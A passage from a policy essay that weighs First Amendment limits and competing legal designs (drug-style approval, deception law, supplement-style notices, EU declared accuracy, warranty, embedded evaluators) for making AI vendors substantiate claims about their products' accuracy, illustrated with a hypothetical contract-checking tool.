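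The length of a notice matters too. The plan to make drug commercials include the full brief summary would work more like a ban than a disclosure rule if the summary didn't fit.

It's less clear how far *Zauderer* applies when the company hasn't advertised anything misleading. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, such as its sources and whether it includes copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the March ruling in which Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law.

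Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models, though they don't propose a sale. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support xAI's argument that California was trying to influence what its models say. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, reasoning that the Supreme Court's limited use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising weighed against applying it here. Evidence might still show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, but Bernal found that this gave xAI only a "distinct possibility" of winning.

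xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that xAI's proposal to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale, would call many other AI transparency laws into question. A July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) makes the opposite case, that training data disclosures are commercial speech and *Zauderer* should govern them.

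In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because they required companies to take positions on contested subjects, so it applied strict scrutiny.

Error rates are much closer to training data summaries than to reports on hate speech. They are also more obviously useful than those summaries, since a shopkeeper can do more by knowing that a tool wrongly flags one harmless clause in five than by reading a list of datasets. A lawmaker could make the rule legally safer by copying fair balance and requiring vendors to state errors only when they advertise a success rate. Such a rule would stay close to the original purpose of *Zauderer*, but it would leave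 a real gap, because vendors that advertised no success rate would owe no notice.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The contract checker's statements about itself raise the question of whether the words a language model produces count as speech under the First Amendment. No American appeals court had settled that question by early December 2026.

The first prominent ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the companies compared their chatbot's characters to video game characters, which courts protect. Judge Anne Conway replied that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). She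 said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage," and she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to the Free Speech Center. The parties later settled, so nobody appealed the ruling.

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech needs a person who means to communicate. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes their use of an old case in which a court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free speech rights. The EFF and other critics of the ruling in Garcia's case answer that developers and users make expressive choices that shape a chatbot's output. Without protection, the EFF argues, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that the output is speech rather than conduct,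 and that letting officials decide what AI may say would be worse. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's answers about politics, but it has little bearing on a confidence figure, which a developer can measure and correct without anyone's opinions being at stake.

No decision in 2026 has settled the matter. On July 24 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The case can proceed whether or not the output is generally protected speech, because the First Amendment has never fully protected defamation. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual plan to use what the chatbot allegedly disclosed about Google to prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the statements were false or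 recklessly disregarded the truth. If courts accept such evidence, a customer suing the contract checker's vendor could cite the tool's output about its own testing, though that output could also be false.

In August a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies, holding that the First Amendment protects a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it (Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticized the decision). If other courts follow, AI companies may find it harder to claim protection for what their systems select to show a user. A Florida court may address chatbots more directly in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, and the widow who sued replied in October that the company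 can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Whether AI output counts as speech may matter less for claims of competence than the disputes over that question suggest. An AI contract checker might display "I review all types of contract" to a shopkeeper when it can't. If that output is speech, it is misleading commercial speech and fails the first step of *Central Hudson*. If it isn't speech, the government can regulate it like any other product feature. Either way, a rule that a displayed "95%" must match test results would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

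Rules about the answers themselves carry a greater risk. A requirement that a chatbot express doubt about historical questions would dictate the content of noncommercial speech, if the output is speech at all. The FTC's proposed policy on AI accuracy is open to this objection because it concerns how systems answer as well as how companies describe them.

### The European ban

Directive 2001/83/EC requires European Union member states to prohibit advertising prescription drugs to the public, a restriction that American courts would almost certainly reject. Companies may still advertise the drugs to doctors. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that a company may put a drug's official leaflet online, complete and unaltered, for people who look for it, but a summary written to sell the drug can still be illegal advertising.

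Applied to AI, the European approach would let the contract checker's vendor advertise to law firms and publish its full test report, but not advertise to shopkeepers. In the United States, that ban would probably fail at the fourth step of *Central Hudson*, because the government could instead allow the advertisements and require them to state the false alarm rate.

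## Competing ways to regulate AI claims

The First Amendment probably leaves room for a rule that makes AI vendors prove what they advertise. Whether the United States should adopt one is a separate matter, because lawmakers have several other designs to choose from. The argument for borrowing from drug law has four premises:

1. Buyers can't check an AI system's competence for themselves.
2. Sellers hold the evidence.
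3. A duty to prove claims makes sellers produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.
4. That duty can work without approval before sale.

If all four are true, the law should require vendors to prove claims of competence before making them, even if no agency approves their products.

### What buyers can check

The obvious objection to the view that buyers can't check AI claims is that software is easier to test than a drug. A shopkeeper can try a contract checker right away, and a company with a purchasing department can run it on a thousand old contracts.

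A trial shows whether the checker is fast and can handle a photographed page, but it shows much less about how often the checker misses something. Suppose a shopkeeper's contracts contain 12 risky clauses a year and the checker finds 90% of them, not the advertised 99%. The shopkeeper would still have a 28% chance of a year without a miss (0.9¹²). In the other years the shopkeeper might not notice the misses, since someone who could spot every risky clause wouldn't need the checker.

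Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that exaggerated claims leave consumers, regulators and outside researchers to evaluate the technology, though they often lack the skills or access to do so. One of her examples is the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image recognition benchmark. Outside researchers sometimes succeed, as when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found gender and racial bias in commercial facial recognition software. Their study led the companies to improve the software, but customers had already been using it before the bias was found.

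Large buyers with their own test data can check an AI system's error rates, but the buyer is often not the person the system affects, as AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) repeatedly points out. A loan applicant, for example, can't test the program a bank uses to screen applications, however thoroughly the bank has tested it. It is therefore safer to claim only that most people can't check error rates, and not to extend the claim to qualities that anyone can see in a ten-minute trial.

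### Who holds the evidence

Sellers often don't have the evidence for their claims because nobody has it. The contract checker's vendor has never compared its program with a senior lawyer. If it built the program on a rented model, the relevant knowledge is also split among several parties. The model's developer knows what was in the training data, the vendor knows how it set up the product, and customers know what happened after they signed.

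The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, describes the same difficulty in finding the cause of a harm. If a model produces racial stereotypes, the cause may lie in the training data, in how the developer cleaned it, or in what the company lets users ask.

The premise is more convincing as a claim that sellers can get the evidence more easily than anyone else. The vendor has the product and the records of its use, and it can refuse to rent a model from a developer that won't answer questions. But it can't find out on its own whether the model was trained on the contracts in its test. AI Now demands, at minimum, mandatory documentation of general-purpose models, including their training data, so that others can evaluate the products built on them. Without that documentation, the law would require the vendor to provide information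 that only the developer has.

### Whether the duty produces evidence

AI Now uses the history of drugs to argue that regulation creates knowledge. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's view that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. But those companies had to satisfy the FDA before they could sell anything, so the example is better evidence for requiring approval before sale than for a duty that applies when companies make claims.

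Dietary supplements are a closer test. Under a 1994 law, a supplement maker can say how its product affects the body ("supports immunity") without FDA approval if it has evidence for the statement. It doesn't have to give the FDA that evidence, even if the agency asks for it.

For *Dietary Supplements* (2012), the HHS Office of Inspector General asked to see the evidence for 119 weight-loss and immune-support products. The makers of 72 of them sent 1,624 documents, of which 557 were human studies. None of those studies met all of the FDA's recommendations for good evidence, and only 2% tested the product on sale. One study offered in support of a green tea extract had people drink ordinary brewed tea, and one company sent a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper. The figures don't describe the whole industry, because the investigators picked the products by hand and the makers answered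 voluntarily, but companies that chose to reply had no reason to send their worst material.

A duty to hold evidence therefore does little if nobody can ask to see it. The FTC can ask, and AI Now points out that the agency could use its existing powers to make AI companies back up their public claims. The order against Workado also requires the company to post a description of its evidence online, where anyone can read it.

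Sellers can also avoid most of the duty by claiming less. AI Now thinks makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely than drug companies to promise something specific enough to test.

### Acting without approval

AI Now doubts that regulators can do much once a product is on sale. It finds that the FDA's power is greatest before approval and drops sharply afterward, and that big technology companies treat fines as a routine business expense. The FDA's record on supplements supports this view, since the agency took seven years to ban ephedra, an ingredient linked to strokes.

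The contract checker's test takes a lawyer about 175 hours, which costs $52,500 at $300 an hour. If the vendor sees a 5% chance that a regulator will challenge an untested claim, the penalty has to exceed $1.05 million before skipping the test costs more, on average, than it saves. None of the companies in the FTC's cases about performance claims paid more than $1 million. Vendors have other reasons to test, such as keeping customers and finding bugs, but the threat of a penalty adds little to them.

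The 5% chance of a challenge is the easiest part of this calculation to change. If vendors had to publish their tests, rivals and journalists could spot a missing one in minutes. If that raised the chance of a challenge to 50%, a penalty of $105,000 would be enough to deter vendors.

So the duty can work without approval, but probably only if the evidence is public. Approval is still better where no later penalty could repair the damage, as with software that sets a patient's insulin dose.

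### Approval before sale

Supporters of approval like it because the company has to prove its case before anyone gets hurt. AI Now adds that the FDA evaluates both whether a drug is safe and whether it works. AI companies prefer red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, but there the company chooses the measures and looks only for harm. The FDA's method is also flexible, because the agency agrees with each drug company on the outcomes a trial must measure. An AI regulator could likewise set one test for loan screening and another for contract review.

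Even so, when asked whether America needs an FDA for AI, many of the participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form," and the report takes no position on a new agency. Its main doubt is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, so nobody can test one for safety and efficacy the way drugs are tested. The report suggests that approval fits finished applications better, and that regulators of general-purpose models might learn more from how financial regulators handle risks to the whole system. It also raises a concern about funding, since by one 2022 estimate, fees from the companies the FDA regulates fund 65% of its work.

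The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends the kind of approval requirement that AI Now doubts. After interviewing 20 experts, it compared general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and proposed requiring approval for the models themselves, with a second approval for products in high-risk fields. It reasons that a fault in one model spreads to everything built on it. The institute admits that the cost could leave only large companies in the market, that the FDA judges products in narrow contexts, and that regulators may come to depend on the industry's own experts.

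For claims of competence, AI Now has the better argument. If a regulator approved the model underneath the contract checker, a shopkeeper still would not know whether the checker handles leases well. The institute's case is stronger for dangers that spread, such as help with cybercrime. But one of its smaller proposals would help the shopkeeper directly by making companies tell users which general-purpose model a product runs on, much as drug advertisements must print a drug's established name beside its brand name.

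An approval requirement also has to cover a product's rivals. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) describes the therapy chatbot Woebot, which once operated in more than 120 countries. It shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the FDA hadn't worked out how to regulate such a system and partly because of competition from chatbots that never applied for approval.

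Congress has started to consider requiring approval for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

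The bills are therefore mainly about danger, and a model could satisfy any of them while its developer exaggerated how well the model reads contracts. The bills could still affect what companies say, because a government evaluator who had seen all of a developer's results would know when a launch announcement left out the bad ones.

### Deception law and products that can't work

Supporters of general deception law point out that it already exists, covers every seller, costs an honest vendor nothing in advance, and doesn't require anyone to define an AI company. That definition could be awkward. In one report, AI Now asks whether it would include Walmart, which develops AI for its own use. But in the same report, AI Now complains that enforcement usually starts with a news story, a whistleblower or an outside audit, often long after the harm, so help tends to go to people whose cases got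 attention.

Some critics want a stricter rule for products that could never do what their sellers promise. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such products Impossible AI. His examples, which he takes from other researchers without judging whether each is impossible, include software sold as able to detect emotions, sexuality or criminal tendencies. The Israeli company Faception says it can tell from a photograph whether someone is a terrorist, and has called its method "objective like blood testing."

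The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, has recommended banning emotion detection entirely. The EU's AI Act bans it at work and in education, and also bans inferring traits such as sexual orientation from biometric data, with exemptions for law enforcement. Sharma thinks the FTC could treat many such products as deceptive, but he doesn't argue for a general ban. He notes that the FTC has no authority over police departments or banks.

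A ban would go further than drug law, which makes the seller prove that a drug works but has no list of impossible cures. If the same rule applied to Faception, the company would need a sound study showing that faces reveal terrorists. Regulators wouldn't have to win the argument over whether the task is possible in principle, which Sharma names as one of the main obstacles to a ban.

Lawmakers could also easily call a task impossible when it is only difficult. Thais wrote in 2024 that safe and reliable driverless cars were still some way off. By November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Reading criminality from a face is different, because better software can't find a trait that faces don't show. Unlike a duty to prove claims, a ban can also stop a police department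 from building such a system for itself without advertising it.

### The supplement model

Congressional Research Service's *Food and Dietary Supplement Labeling Claims* (2025) sets out three kinds of claim, with very different rules.

| Claim | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Health claim | Calcium reduces the risk of osteoporosis | The FDA must approve the claim first, on "significant scientific agreement" |
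| Nutrient content claim | High in calcium | The product must contain at least 20% of the daily reference value |
| Structure/function claim | Builds stronger bones | The claim must not mislead |

A supplement maker that uses a structure/function claim must also notify the FDA within 30 days of putting the product on sale and print a disclaimer that the agency hasn't evaluated the claim. The maker can't claim that the product treats or prevents a disease.

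This approach could appeal to anyone who wants light regulation of AI. Small companies can enter the market cheaply, the agency gets a list of who is claiming what, buyers learn that nobody has checked the claims, and the most dangerous promises remain prohibited. The contract checker's vendor would notify the FTC that its program "helps you understand contracts," print a disclaimer, and never say that the program replaces a lawyer.

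The record with supplements is discouraging. When the inspector general's investigators asked for the notification letters for 127 products, the FDA could find letters for only 21. Of those letters, 17 lacked required information and 11 listed claims that didn't match the label. Nine products had no disclaimer, and 26 made forbidden disease claims, some of them about HIV. Part of this was bad filing, because the FDA kept scanned letters that nobody could search by keyword. A decent database would fix that.

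Better filing wouldn't make people read the disclaimer. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a review of 11 studies in which consumers mostly missed the notice or said that it didn't change their view. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, almost half of supplement users wrongly thought that a government agency must approve the effectiveness of herbal and weight-loss products before sale. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that government-mandated disclaimers benefit consumers. That conclusion is too broad if it covers the drug facts box, which improved people's choices in randomized trials. But the box gives numbers, while the supplement notice only discloses that the FDA hasn't evaluated the claim.

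The FDA doesn't seem to think repeating the notice helps much either. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the agency said it would stop enforcing a rule that the disclaimer appear on every label panel with such a claim, and admitted that it had "rarely, if ever" enforced it. The industry's main trade group has since petitioned the agency to change the rule permanently.

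Limits on wording don't work well either. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) reports two surveys. In the first, about 40% of people shown a label for an invented supplement, Viadin H, that mentioned the heart thought it would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, against about 20% of those whose label mentioned the brain. In the second, about fish oil, 62.5% of people who saw the permitted phrase "supports heart health" thought the product would help prevent heart attacks. The figure was 60.3% for wording the FDA had reviewed, which said the oil may reduce the risk of heart disease, and 53.9% for a label with no claim. The vague phrase persuaded at least as many people as the explicit one, with less evidence behind it. If a rule barred the contract checker's vendor from promising to review leases, the vendor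 could write "supports confident signing," and many shopkeepers would take that as the same promise.

The rule for nutrient content claims is more promising. It sets a numerical threshold for using an ordinary word, and an AI regulator could do the same. The regulator might let a contract tool call itself "high accuracy" only if it found at least 95% of the risky clauses in an independent test and wrongly flagged no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The contract checker would fail because it wrongly flags 20% of harmless clauses. Such a rule needs an agreed test for each task, so it could cover contract review or speech transcription, but not a general-purpose chatbot.

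Cooper and colleagues apply the comparison with supplements to chatbots that people use for their mental wellbeing. They interviewed 24 experts, analyzed more than 100 policy documents and arrived at two questions. The first is whether the tool guarantees specific relief to specific people, as an over-the-counter drug does, or only general benefits, as a supplement does. The second is whether its maker is responsible for delivering the treatment effectively, as a primary care provider is, or has no such responsibility, like a yoga instructor. The experts thought it was better for makers to take responsibility for delivery. They disagreed about the supplement-like tools, which some considered responsible because they make modest promises and pose little risk.

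Matching the required evidence to the vendor's promises is sensible. A chatbot that offers cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia should be backed by a trial, and one that offers a pleasant chat needn't be. But the vendor chooses the promise, and users may ignore it. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 80% thought ChatGPT was an effective alternative to therapy, though its maker wasn't selling it as one.

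### Declared accuracy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to measure accuracy and report it to their customers. The European Commission's *Article 15* says these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy. Supporters can argue that this gives buyers accuracy figures without a government agency having to test every product, and that it covers vendors who never advertise.

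It is difficult to choose which performance measure to report. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes the Act's breadth as a central challenge, because the same articles cover many technologies and uses. The contract checker shows how much the choice matters. It found 99% of risky clauses, but only 45% of the clauses it flagged were risky. It classified 83% of all clauses correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would have classified 86% correctly. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but until those exist, providers will have a lot of freedom to choose their own measures.

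An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Providers of systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, have until August 2, 2028.

Even then, the duty applies to a general-purpose model only when someone builds a high-risk system with it, and a contract checker for shopkeepers probably isn't high-risk. The instructions go to the organization using the system, so an employer would see the declared accuracy of a hiring program, but a rejected applicant might not.

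### Warranty and product liability

A buyer who relied on a false claim can also sue. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual statement about goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The buyer has to show that the statement was untrue and caused a loss, but not that the seller lied or had no evidence. Warranty suits are attractive because they compensate the person who was harmed, require no advance decision by a regulator, and give a company that expects to pay damages a reason to test its product. The company's insurer would probably ask for the test results too.

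Courts disagree on whether online software counts as goods, but suppose they apply the Code to the contract checker. A shopkeeper pays $480 a year, and the checker misses a lease clause that costs $30,000. The first problem is proof, because a single miss proves very little. Even if the 99% claim were true, about one customer in twenty with five risky clauses would see at least one miss (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%). Two misses in five clauses would be much better evidence, since a program that good would miss that many only about once in a thousand cases.

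The second problem is that software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid, and few lawyers would take a case worth $480. If 10,000 shopkeepers sued together for a year's fees, they could seek $4.8 million, far more than the FTC has collected over any claim about AI performance. But many terms of service also rule out group lawsuits.

Product liability could help more where a false claim leads to physical harm, but it wouldn't help with a bad lease. AI Now warns that plaintiffs would have trouble proving what caused the harm, because an AI product may combine components from several companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants lawmakers to clarify how liability is divided among those companies. Otherwise the contract checker's vendor could blame the model's developer, whose terms probably say that customers must check its output.

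### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading AI developers have recently agreed to outside evaluations that no law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

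Placing evaluators inside AI developers with employee-like access could be a good check on claims, because they can see things that a regulator reading an advertisement can't. If a developer ran a benchmark ten times and published only the best score, an evaluator inside the company might find the other nine.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave. The arrangements also apply only to companies that agree to them. The contract checker's vendor is unlikely to have METR in its office, but it could pay an independent laboratory for one well-designed test and publish the results, good or bad.

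### The designs compared

| Design | Who bears the burden | When | Does it reach general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The company, which must prove that its product works | Before sale | Disputed: the Ada Lovelace Institute would include them, and AI Now doubts that approval suits them |
| Deception law | The seller must hold evidence; the regulator must show that it didn't, or that the claim misleads | Evidence before the claim, enforcement after it | Yes, if the developer makes a specific claim |
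| Ban on impossible AI | Whoever wants the ban, who must persuade lawmakers that the task can't be done | Before sale or use | Only for the banned uses |
| Supplement model | The seller must hold evidence and notify the agency; the agency must prove a claim false or misleading | Notice within 30 days after sales begin | Yes, but it would ask little of them |
| EU declared accuracy | The provider, which must measure and declare accuracy | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only as part of a high-risk system |
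| Warranty and product liability | The buyer or injured person, who must prove the fault and the loss | After the loss | Yes, for specific promises and for defects, subject to the terms of sale |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, who must find the problem | For as long as the company allows access | Yes, at the companies that agree |
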